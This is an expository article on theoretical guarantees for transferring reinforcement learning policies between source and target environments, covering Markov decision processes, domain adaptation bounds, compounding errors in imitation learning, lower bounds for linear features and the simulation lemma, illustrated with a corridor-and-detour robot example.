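# Theoretical Guarantees for Transferring Reinforcement Learning Policies Between Environments

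## Environments, policies and what a transfer guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent often has to work somewhere other than where it learned. For example, a robot may practise in a simulator and then walk on a real floor. The source is the environment where the agent learned, and the target is the environment where it must perform.

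Some mismatch between the training and deployment environments is hard to avoid. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) points out that engineers can build simulators from existing data when new data is expensive, but that these simulators are only ever approximately right and can be badly wrong outside the conditions the data covers. Researchers who study the theory of transfer ask how much reward the agent will lose because of the mismatch, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that loss.

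### Environments as Markov decision processes

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H. Some authors let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for little. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which plays the same role in its formulas as H does elsewhere.

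A policy π assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state or history of observations. Its value in an environment M, written V(π, M), is the total reward it earns there on average. The best policy for M is π*(M).

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, π*(M) follows from working backwards. At the last step the best action is simply the one with the highest reward. At any earlier step h, the value of an action is

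Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the value of being in s′ one step later. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state that follows. This calculation is a Bellman backup. A learning agent does not know P and r and has to estimate them, or estimate Q directly, from experience. If that experience comes from the wrong environment, the error enters at every backup.

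### A corridor and a detour

For example, a robot might have to cross a building and choose once, at the start, between two routes. The first is a corridor of 100 steps, where each step ends the episode in failure with probability p and arrival gives a reward of 1. The second is a detour that always gives a reward of 0.6.

A Bellman backup along the corridor multiplies the value by 1 − p at each step, so the whole corridor has value (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Suppose p is 0.001 in the source and 0.01 in the target.

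| | Source (p = 0.001) | Target (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the corridor | 0.905 | 0.366 |
| Value of the detour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best policy | Corridor | Detour |

A robot trained in the source environment takes the corridor. In the target environment it earns 0.366, which is 0.234 less than the 0.6 it could have earned.

The chance of failure at each step differs by less than one percentage point between the two buildings, but over 100 steps that difference compounds into 0.539 of value. The simulation lemma gives the standard bound on this compounding. The loss relative to the target's best policy does not grow smoothly with p, because the corridor remains the better choice until p reaches about 0.0051. At p = 0.005 the robot would have lost nothing relative to the best policy, even though the corridor's value would have dropped by about 0.3.

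Total reward in this example never exceeds 1, as in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A theorem that limits the loss to 1 is vacuous on that scale, because no policy can lose more than that. Chi and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so values can be as large as the horizon. Bounds from the two conventions need rescaling before they can be compared.

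### What may differ between source and target

In the corridor, only the transition probabilities change. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate other possible changes with mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill and receives −1 for every step. A stronger motor or a more slippery hill changes the transition probabilities. Basing the reward on the car's distance from the goal changes the reward function. Describing the car by its velocity alone changes what the agent observes, and removing the action "neutral" changes what it can do.

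When the state or action spaces differ, the source policy may not be defined in the target. Lazaric (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of moving a mountain car to a three-dimensional landscape, which increases the state variables from two to four and the actions from three to five. A person or an algorithm must first supply a mapping between the two sets of states and actions. Actions with the same name can also have different effects. Taylor and Stone imagine a car that faces the other way, so that "forward" accelerates it in the opposite direction.

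Sometimes only the observations change between environments, and the underlying task stays the same. Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026) study this case in *Learning to Undo*, with examples such as a switch from greyscale to colour, a new frame of reference or a different set of sensors. They assume that some "undo map" turns each target observation back into the source observation for the same state. An agent that knew the map could apply it and then follow its source policy with no loss. Without the map, the change can hurt performance. In one of their experiments, a tenfold increase in the size of the observation was enough to leave an agent that learned from scratch far short of the optimum.

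Experimental benchmarks cover these differences unevenly. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 55 benchmarks in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Of these, 42 vary the states (mostly where an episode starts and how the level is laid out), 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the transition probabilities. Only one varies just the transition probabilities, and none varies just the rewards. They explain that it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated world than to give it adjustable physics. We may therefore learn rather little from good benchmark results about a case like the corridor.

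### A limit on the loss in one named target

A transfer guarantee can bound the loss in one specified target environment, establish good average performance over many environments, or establish faster learning in the target. Proving one of these need not help prove the others.

The limit on loss concerns a particular source S and a particular target T. It has the form

V(π*(T), T) − V(π, T) ≤ B,

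where π is the policy from the source and B is a number that depends on how far apart S and T are. The usual setting is zero-shot transfer, in which the agent uses its policy in the target with no training there. For the corridor, any correct B must be at least 0.234. To compute B one needs some information about the target, for instance an upper limit on p.

Judging the similarity of two environments by eye is a poor substitute for such a number. Taylor and Stone describe two hallways that are identical except at the far end, where the agent must turn one way or the other. The turn that leads to a reward in the target is the opposite of the one in the source. The optimal policies agree in every state but one, yet the source policy gets no reward in the target. An agent that starts learning from that policy may well do worse than one that learns from scratch, an effect called negative transfer.

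### Good average performance over many environments

The target environment is often unknown in advance. A common assumption is that a single probability distribution D generates both the training environments and the target. Kirk and colleagues describe such a collection of environments as a contextual MDP, in which a context, such as a random seed or a vector of physical parameters, determines the environment and stays constant throughout an episode. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on the full range of levels.

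What counts as good performance depends on the policy chosen for comparison, and Ye and colleagues give two definitions. Let π*(D) be the single policy with the highest value averaged over D. A policy π is ε-optimal *in expectation* if

E[V(π*(D), M) − V(π, M)] ≤ ε,

and ε-optimal *in instance* if

E[V(π*(M), M) − V(π, M)] ≤ ε.

Both criteria average over environments M drawn from D. Optimality in expectation compares π with π*(D), a single policy used in every environment. Optimality in instance compares π with the optimal policy for each environment, which is a stricter test because that policy does at least as well as π*(D) in every M. Because of the averaging, π can meet either criterion and still have a large loss in a rare environment.

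Suppose the robot faces the source building or the target building with equal probability and cannot tell which. Always taking the corridor earns 0.635 on average and always taking the detour earns 0.6, so the corridor is optimal in expectation. Specialists would take the corridor in one building and the detour in the other and average 0.752, so the corridor policy falls 0.117 short of optimality in instance. More training on the same two buildings will not close this gap, because the robot has to choose before it sees anything that tells them apart.

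Experimenters often report a different quantity, the generalisation gap, which is the average reward in the training environments minus the average reward in the test environments. Generalisation bounds in supervised learning control the analogous quantity. Kirk and colleagues warn that a bad policy can have a small gap, since an agent that acts at random will probably have a gap near zero. The detour has a gap of exactly zero between source and target, but it gives up 0.305 of the available reward in the source.

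### Faster learning in the target

If the agent can keep learning in the target environment, a guarantee can cover how fast it learns. Theorists measure this speed in two ways.

Sample complexity is the number of interactions, or of environments, that an algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Chi and colleagues give the benchmark for a single environment with S states and A actions. They assume a generative model, meaning that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state without having to get there first. Even then, some MDPs exist on which no algorithm can reliably come within ε of the best value with fewer than about

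S·A / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples. A result like this, which rules out every algorithm on the hardest problem of a class, is a lower bound. A fairly simple method matches it up to logarithmic factors: sample every action in every state equally often, estimate the transition probabilities by counting, and plan in the estimated environment, with a tiny random perturbation of the rewards. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, an effective horizon of 100 and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, the expression comes to 4 billion, leaving constants and logarithms aside. That is a worst case, but it explains the appeal of reusing what an agent has already learned.

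Regret measures what the agent loses while it learns. Over K episodes in an environment M, with policy πₖ in episode k,

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V(π*(M), M) − V(πₖ, M)].

A robot that keeps to the corridor in the target has a regret of 234 after a thousand episodes. If it instead tries the corridor 20 times, counts about 7 arrivals rather than the 18 it expected from the source, and switches permanently to the detour, its regret stops growing at about 4.7. For a single environment with no earlier knowledge, the lower bound that Chi and colleagues report grows as √(S·A·H³·K), with rewards of up to 1 per step. A transfer theorem should replace this with a smaller bound.

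Mahajan and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs strictly fewer target samples than learning from scratch if the undo map is linear and the source's optimal action values are a linear function of the features that the agent observes. The algorithm plays the same fixed sequences of actions in source and target, and fits the undo map that makes the average observations agree at each time step. It then runs the source policy through the fitted map. It needs no reward signal from the target while it adapts.

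That comparison does not count source samples, which is a common and consequential choice. Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting only the time spent in the target and counting total time, and they found that most methods left out the time spent training in the source. Leaving it out is fair if the source policy already exists, but less fair if someone has to train it for the transfer.

Good initial performance does not guarantee fast learning either. Lazaric gives the example of two goals in different places with slightly different rewards. A policy that heads for the goal with the smaller reward loses little at first, but an agent that starts with it collects no experience of the route to the better goal, so it may learn more slowly than an agent that starts with a random policy.

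### How the question arose

Transfer in reinforcement learning began as an experimental subject. When Taylor and Stone surveyed 34 methods in 2009, they wrote that the empirical work "has outpaced the theoretical". They knew of only one analysis of the theoretical properties of transfer, by Phillips in 2006, which calculates how well the optimal policy of one MDP will do in another. They thought this calculation might take more computation than learning the target task directly. Their survey also mentions a narrower proof, by Talvitie and Singh in 2007, that the time needed to choose among candidate mappings between two tasks depends on the number of candidates and not on the size of the problem. But no method they covered could guarantee that a given source would be of any use.

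Three years later, Lazaric described what a guarantee on learning might look like. The error of a learned solution splits into an approximation error, which remains however much data the agent has, and an estimation error, which shrinks as the agent collects more samples. Transfer could reduce the approximation error by finding a better representation, or the estimation error by using each target sample more efficiently. Lazaric knew of no finite-sample analysis of this kind for any transfer algorithm in reinforcement learning, and concluded that none had "strong theoretical guarantees". He suggested combining existing theory on transfer in supervised learning with existing theory on single-task reinforcement learning.

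By the time Kirk and colleagues wrote their survey, attention had moved to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy, and to zero-shot use. They left theory out because experimental work was more widely studied, but gave their opinion that it is "almost certainly impossible" to prove guarantees on learning performance from the structure of a contextual MDP alone. They gave no proof, but the reason is that the definition allows a new context to have rewards and transitions unrelated to those of all the earlier ones. Any positive theorem therefore has to add an assumption about what the environments share.

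Such theorems are now their own line of research. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) cites earlier papers on the provable benefits of transferring representations, the sample complexity of learning several tasks, and the limits of transfer.

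## Why the guarantees of supervised learning do not carry over

In supervised learning, a program receives examples labelled with the correct answers, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and learns to predict the answers for new examples. Theorists can bound its error on new examples from the same distribution and, under further assumptions, from a different one. Their proofs rely on properties of labelled data that data from an MDP lacks, even if the environment never changes.

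### The bound for a single distribution

Suppose F is a finite set of prediction rules, or hypotheses, and a learner measures the error rate of every rule on the same n labelled examples, which come independently from one distribution. For one rule chosen beforehand, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the measured error rate is off by t or more at no more than 2·exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the |F| rules is at most |F| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in F satisfies

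|true error of h − measured error of h| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ).

This uniform convergence bound holds for all the rules at once, so it also holds for whichever rule the learner picks after looking at the data. With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.03. A trillion rules would raise it only to 0.04, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. For infinite classes, a quantity called the VC dimension takes the place of the logarithm. For linear classifiers, it is the number of features plus one.

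### The bound for a change of distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended this kind of result to a source and a target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the email of current users and now has to work for a new user, who has not marked any messages yet. Leaving sampling error aside, their bound for any rule h in F is

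err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½·div(S, T) + λ.

The first term, err_S(h), is the error rate of h in the source, where the learner has labels and can measure it.

The divergence, div(S, T), compares only the inputs, not their labels. Any two rules in F disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions, over all pairs of rules. The more familiar total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also includes events that have no bearing on the errors of rules in F. Half the divergence is never larger than the total variation distance and is often smaller.

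The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_S + err_T that any single rule in F achieves. Ben-David and colleagues call the rule that achieves it the ideal joint hypothesis, h*.

In the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Moving from target to source changes that rate by at most half the divergence. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

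To estimate the divergence, a learner can pool unlabelled inputs from both domains, mark each with its domain, and train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction a of the source inputs and a fraction b of the target inputs, the estimate is 2(1 − a − b). Half the estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing, 0.6 if it is right 80% of the time in each domain, and 1 if it is always right, which makes the bound vacuous. Strictly, the classifier must be one that separates inputs by whether two rules in F disagree on them. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for linear rules, so in their experiments Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier, which can underestimate the divergence.

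### What no adaptation algorithm can do

λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a learner with enough target labels to measure it would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assume that λ is small, which seems reasonable for product reviews, where "excellent" is praise whatever the product.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, and consider two possible targets, one where the labels agree with the source and one where every label is reversed. A learner with source labels and unlabelled target inputs gets the same data in both cases, so it returns the same rule. That rule's error rates in the two targets add up to 1, so in at least one of them it does no better than random guessing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that a divergence of zero might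 not be enough for adaptation. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that if λ is too large, a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct in the target.

A small λ does not guarantee transfer either. If the target inputs lie where the source has no data, the source labels do not determine the target labels, even if one rule is perfect in both domains.

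Lowering the divergence can raise λ, the best joint error. Many methods lower the divergence by training a neural network to produce features on which source and target look alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best joint error was much higher on such features than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network. Other bounds omit λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that replaces it with the error of one domain's true labelling rule in the other domain, but that error also depends on the target labels.

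### The policy chooses its own data

A spam filter does not affect which emails arrive next, but in an MDP the current action helps determine the next state. A new policy therefore leads to a different distribution of states from the old one, so evaluating it on the old policy's data is a transfer problem even though the environment is the same.

Coverage describes how well the data represent the states and actions that the policy in question will visit. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, which Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, trace to work by Munos in 2003. It is the largest value of the ratio

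(probability that the policy visits state s and takes action a) / (probability of s and a in the data),

over all states and actions and, in many theorems, over all policies as well. If the coefficient is C and an estimate of action values has an average error of ε on the data, its average error on the states and actions that the policy visits is at most C·ε.

In the example of the corridor and the detour, if the robot that collected the data took the detour in one episode out of ten, the coefficient for a policy that always takes the detour is 10. If that robot always took the corridor, the coefficient is infinite, and the data contain nothing about the detour.

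Long horizons make this much worse. Suppose that at each of the corridor's 100 steps the robot can either go on or turn back, that turning back ends the episode, and that the data come from a robot that chose between the two at random. A policy that always goes on takes the hundredth step 2¹⁰⁰ times as often as the random robot. The coefficient is therefore about 10³⁰, even though the random robot tries both actions equally often at every step it reaches. Theorems that assume a moderate coefficient do not apply to such cases. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) calls that assumption "quite limiting".

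### Small errors accumulate

Imitation learning looks like the part of reinforcement learning closest to supervised learning. Behaviour cloning, for example, trains a classifier using the action an expert took in each state as the correct label. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the classifier's errors compound and that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

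Let ε be the learner's error rate, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until the learner first departs from the expert, it sees the same states as the expert, so the chance that it departs at some point in an episode is at most Hε. After that it may be in states that the expert never visited. Its low error rate does not apply there, and it can lose up to 1 on every remaining step, so up to H in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

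Hε × H = H²ε.

With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 100, the maximum possible loss. In 100 separate classification problems, the same error rate would lead to one mistake on average.

The square reflects a real effect, not just a loose proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. The program is given the correct previous output during training but has to use its own afterwards. For an error rate of 1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, because a wrong output tends to make the next one wrong too.

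The size of the loss also depends on how much reward a mistake can forfeit. In the corridor the total reward is at most 1, so the bound shrinks to Hε. Suppose a robot copies an expert through the source corridor and at each step has a 0.001 chance of a wrong move that ends the episode. Its value falls from 0.905 to 0.819, a loss of 0.086, which is within the bound of 0.1. Errors in a learned model of the environment accumulate in a similar way, as the simulation lemma describes.

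Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions it would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The error rate ε is now measured in the learner's own states. If a single wrong action reduces total reward by at most u when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most uHε. This is a large improvement where the expert can recover within a few steps. Where a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H. DAgger also needs an expert during training, which for transfer means an expert in the target environment.

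More recent work has weakened the case against plain behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) bounded the loss in terms of the number of demonstrations, n, instead of a given ε. For a finite policy class Π and rewards of up to 1 per step, the standard analysis gives a loss of order H²·log|Π|/n. They proved that training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action, gives a loss of order H·log|Π|/n if the expert is deterministic and the same policy applies at every step. To prove this, they analysed whole episodes instead of single steps. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss on a fixed reward scale did not increase with the horizon.

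The H²ε bound remains correct if we know only the learner's ε. But part of the supposed penalty for long horizons came from how theorists had analysed the problem. Some penalty remains, because Foster and colleagues also proved that quadratic dependence on the horizon is unavoidable in general when the expert's policy is stochastic.

### Rewards appear only for the actions tried

Without an expert, the learner has no correct labels. A single labelled email can be used to test each of a million spam filters, which is why 10,000 emails were enough to test them all. An episode in an MDP, however, shows only the rewards of the actions the agent took. A robot that goes down the corridor a thousand times learns nothing about whether the reward for the detour is 0.6 or 0.1.

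Hoeffding's inequality still applies to any single policy, so 10,000 episodes would estimate its value about as accurately as before. Evaluating a million unrelated policies this way would take 10 billion episodes. The learner could instead act at random and, for each policy, use only the episodes in which its random actions happened to match the policy's. With two actions and a horizon of 20, about one episode in a million matches a given policy, so this also takes about 10 billion episodes. The first approach loses the logarithmic dependence on the number of policies that made the supervised bound so useful, and the second keeps it but multiplies it by 2ᴴ, where H is the horizon.

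Algorithms that learn action values avoid this enumeration by using Bellman backups as training targets. These targets contain the learner's own estimates of later values and change with the task, which makes data from a source task harder to reuse.

### Good features do not suffice

A good representation does not guarantee a way around these numbers. In practice, a neural network turns each state and action into a list of d numbers, called features, and a simple rule predicts values or actions from them. Two guarantees about features from supervised learning fail in reinforcement learning. The first is that if the correct answer is a linear function of d features, a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to learn it. The second is that if the examples also cover the features well, the fitted function is accurate on any test distribution.

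Du and colleagues built their counterexample on a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level, and exactly one of the 2ᴴ⁻¹ end states has a reward of 1. With nothing to guide it, the agent has to try the end states one by one. Du and colleagues then gave every state a feature vector of length about 1, with all the vectors nearly at right angles to one another. Random vectors have this property, and the number of features needed grows only linearly with H, while the number of states grows exponentially.

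At each level, the optimal value is 1 for the single state on the path to the reward and 0 for the others. A linear function whose weights are that state's feature vector gives about 1 there and about 0 elsewhere, so the features represent the values well. But the learner does not know which vector to use, and it learns almost nothing about the remaining states from a failed attempt. For a horizon of 30, about 33,000 features are enough to represent the values to within 0.1, yet the lower bound is still on the order of hundreds of millions of episodes. A single expert demonstration would reveal the path.

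This example is difficult because the reward is unknown and there is a small approximation error, even if the agent knows all the transition probabilities. Du and colleagues note that earlier work gave an efficient algorithm for deterministic environments with exactly linear optimal values. In the general case, however, exact linearity is not enough. Weisz and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for this case in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), using an exponentially large set of actions.

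*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) adds the condition that the best action is always better than the second best by a fixed margin. In its construction, every action has at least a one-half chance of ending the useful part of the episode. The agent gets information about the best action only if it picks that action from exponentially many or survives to the last level, which it almost never does. A learner with a generative model could start at the last level and would need only polynomially many samples. This matters for transfer because a simulator often lets the learner start from a chosen state, which is not possible in a real building.

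Wang, Foster and Kakade studied learning from a fixed dataset. They assumed that the values of every policy are exactly linear in the features and that the data cover all d directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, estimating the value of a policy can take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples.

1. Each level has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not.
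2. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary ones divided by √(d/2). By linearity, its value has to be √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state on the same level.
3. One of the two actions leads from any state to the special state of the next level. The value of an ordinary state under that action is therefore √(d/2) times the value of an ordinary state one level further on.
4. Over H levels these factors multiply to (d/2)^(H/2). An average reward of (d/2)^(−H/2) at the last level thus becomes a value of 1 at the start, and an average reward of 0 becomes a value of 0.

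The only relevant evidence in the data is the random reward at the last level, which is either 1 or −1 and may be very slightly biased. With 20 features and a horizon of 10, the learner has to distinguish an average reward of 0.00001 from zero, which takes around 10 billion samples. With a horizon of 1, the problem would be ordinary regression. The data cover the features evenly but include none of the special states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite.

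| Result | What the features represent | What the learner can do | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Values of every policy, to within δ | Interact, with transitions known | min{number of states, 2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16)} |
| Du and colleagues | The optimal policy, exactly and with a margin | Interact, with transitions known | min{2ᴴ, 2ᵈ} |
| Wang, Wang and Kakade | Optimal values, exactly and with a gap between actions | Interact, without restarts | 2 to the power c·min{d, H}, for a constant c |
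| Wang, Foster and Kakade | Values of every policy, exactly | Use a fixed dataset | (d/2)ᴴ |

Wang, Foster and Kakade also describe two conditions that avoid this problem. The first is completeness, which requires that a Bellman backup of any linear function is again linear in the features. The second is a small shift between the data and the policy. They measure this shift by a factor at each level, and their error bound contains the product of these factors. The shift must be very small, because even a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 levels multiplies to about 14,000.

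These results mean that a shared representation alone cannot support a guarantee for transfer. Even if training in the source has produced perfect features for the target, a guarantee still requires assumptions about the target's dynamics, the available data or the learner's access to the environment.

### Whether the theory lags

Researchers have long complained about the shortage of theory. Taylor and Stone remarked in 2009 that experiments had outpaced theory. Du and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was "little understanding" of which conditions are necessary for efficient reinforcement learning, and in 2021 Wang, Wang and Kakade still called that understanding "far more limited" than the knowledge of sufficient conditions.

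Joshi and Chowdhary (2021), in *Adaptive Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, name the "lack of principled mechanisms to quickly and efficiently transfer learned policies" as the major bottleneck in the field. They say that starting from a trained model often works in supervised learning but does not always work in reinforcement learning. However, they are concerned with methods more than proofs, and they support their own method mainly with experiments.

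The comparison makes supervised learning look somewhat stronger than it is. Its transfer theory has the impossibility results described above, and its numerical bounds are often useless. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. They used linear classifiers on 1,600 features and had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. The full theorem also adds a correction for sampling error. With 6,000 reviews from each domain, this correction is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews. They left the correction out and wrote that their data were "much too small for the bound to yield meaningful numerical results".

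The classical argument also gives no useful guarantee for large neural networks. There are 2 to the power of 400 million possible networks with 25 million parameters of 16 bits each. With a million training examples, the bound for a finite class limits the gap between true and measured error to about 12, which is useless because the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1. Counting hypotheses therefore cannot explain why such networks work, though other methods of proof may do better.

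Still, the supervised theory was useful in the review experiment. More distant sources did lead to higher error in the target. The bound can also be used to choose how much weight to give source and target examples in training, and the weights chosen this way gave low error in practice. For typical values in this experiment, the bound implies that a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews should ignore the source, however much source data it has. A numerically vacuous bound can thus still help to rank sources and decide how to use data, because the learner can estimate the divergence without target labels. An unlabelled sample of states from an MDP is less informative, since which states appear depends on the policy that collected them.

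The lag therefore seems real, but much of it reflects the difficulty of the problem. An exponential lower bound is a theoretical result, and it rules out an efficient algorithm under the same assumptions. In other cases the theory was unfinished, as the improved analysis of behaviour cloning showed 14 years after the original result. Foster and colleagues think more of this work remains, because the assumptions theorists use are "often too coarse" to explain when imitation is unstable in practice.

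At least one guarantee from supervised learning does carry over. Ye and colleagues call generalisation in reinforcement learning "fundamentally different" from its supervised counterpart, yet they obtain the supervised rate by treating each training environment as a single example. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the policy class and with 1/ε². The resulting policy is ε-optimal in expectation, but this does not guarantee optimality in instance, which requires the policy to be near-optimal in the particular environment it encounters. Supervised learning has no such requirement.

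## Bounds from the distance between two environments

If two environments have nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities, any policy should earn nearly the same in both. The simulation lemma bounds the difference. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh were studying exploration, not transfer. They wanted an algorithm that explores an unknown MDP and finds a near-optimal policy after a number of actions polynomial in the horizon and the number of states. Such an agent can estimate a model from its experience, plan in the model and then act in the real environment. The model is the source and the real environment is the target, so the lemma also applies to a robot that trains in a simulator.

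### The simulation lemma

Let S and T be a source and a target with the same states and actions. Suppose that, for every state and action, the rewards in S and T differ by at most ξr, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of the next state is at most ξtr. Suppose also that the total reward from any state onwards lies between 0 and 1. Then every policy π satisfies

|V(π, S) − V(π, T)| ≤ H(ξr + ξtr).

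The proof uses a hybrid environment that follows the rules of S for the first h steps of an episode and the rules of T afterwards. The hybrid is T when h = 0 and S when h = H. Raising h by one changes the rules at a single step. The reward at that step changes by at most ξr, and at most ξtr of the probability over next states moves from some states to others. Since the remaining value in T is between 0 and 1 in every state, its expectation changes by at most ξtr. Going from T to S takes H such changes, so the value changes by at most H(ξr + ξtr) in total.

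With a discount factor γ and rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound becomes

|V(π, S) − V(π, T)| ≤ ξr/(1−γ) + γ·ξtr/(1−γ)².

The transition term contains the square of the effective horizon because a wrong next state can reduce later reward by up to 1/(1−γ), and this can happen at each of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. Kearns and Singh make precise how 1/(1−γ) acts as a horizon by showing that the return from the first (1/(1−γ))·ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) steps is within ε of the whole discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the return from the first 461 steps is within 1 of the whole return, which can be as large as 100.

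According to Lobel and Parr, Kearns and Singh limited the difference in each individual transition probability in 2002, and Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced this in 2003 with a limit on the difference in the whole distribution of the next state. The newer condition is easier to use in large environments, where many tiny differences can add up to a large one.

### The loss from using the source's best policy

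The lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas a transfer guarantee compares two policies in the target. Let σ be the best policy for S and τ the best policy for T. The loss from using σ in T is

V(τ, T) − V(σ, T) = [V(τ, T) − V(τ, S)] + [V(τ, S) − V(σ, S)] + [V(σ, S) − V(σ, T)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because σ is the best policy in S. Each outer bracket is the change in a single policy's value between the two environments, which the lemma limits to H(ξr + ξtr). The loss is therefore at most

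2H(ξr + ξtr).

The loss from transfer can exceed the bound without the factor of two, so the factor is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors of 100 steps, each with a failure probability of 0.005 per step in the source. In the target, this probability is 0.006 in the corridor the robot happens to choose and 0.004 in the other. The probability of crossing without failure falls by 0.058 in the chosen corridor and rises by 0.064 in the other. The robot's loss is the sum of these changes, 0.122, which is more than the bound of 0.1 without the factor of two and less than the bound of 0.2 with it.

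### The bound for the corridor and the detour

In the running example, the rewards are the same in both buildings, and the failure probability in the corridor rises from 0.001 to 0.01. So ξr = 0 and ξtr = 0.009, and with H = 100 the lemma limits the change in any policy's value to 0.9. The corridor's value changes by 0.539. The doubled bound on the loss is 1.8, which is vacuous, while the actual loss is 0.234.

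The three brackets explain this gap. The detour is the best policy in the target, and its value is the same in both buildings, so the first bracket is 0. In the source, the detour's value is 0.305 lower than the corridor's, so the middle bracket is −0.305. The corridor's value drops by 0.539 from the source to the target, so the third bracket is 0.539. The doubled bound replaces these three numbers with 0.9, 0 and 0.9.

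The bound can also be large when the loss is zero. If the failure probability in the target is 0.005, the corridor is still the better route, but the doubled bound is 0.8.

Limiting the loss to 0.1 in this way requires knowing that the failure probabilities differ by at most 0.0005. If the failure probability is about 0.01, an engineer would need roughly 40,000 steps in the target to estimate it with a standard error of that size. The engineer could instead send the robot down the corridor 100 times, which takes about 6,300 steps, and measure the corridor's value directly with a standard error of 0.05. The lemma is more useful when there are many policies to assess, or when the limit on the mismatch comes from engineering knowledge instead of trials.

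### How tight the lemma is

Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overestimates how errors compound. It allows a probability of ξtr to go astray at every step, and after enough steps this adds up to more than 1. They instead keep track of the overlap between the two distributions of states, which is the probability that the distributions have in common. After one step the overlap is at least 1 − ξtr, after two steps it is at least (1 − ξtr)², and so on. If the rewards agree and total reward is at most 1, the change in value is at most

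1 − (1 − ξtr)ᴴ.

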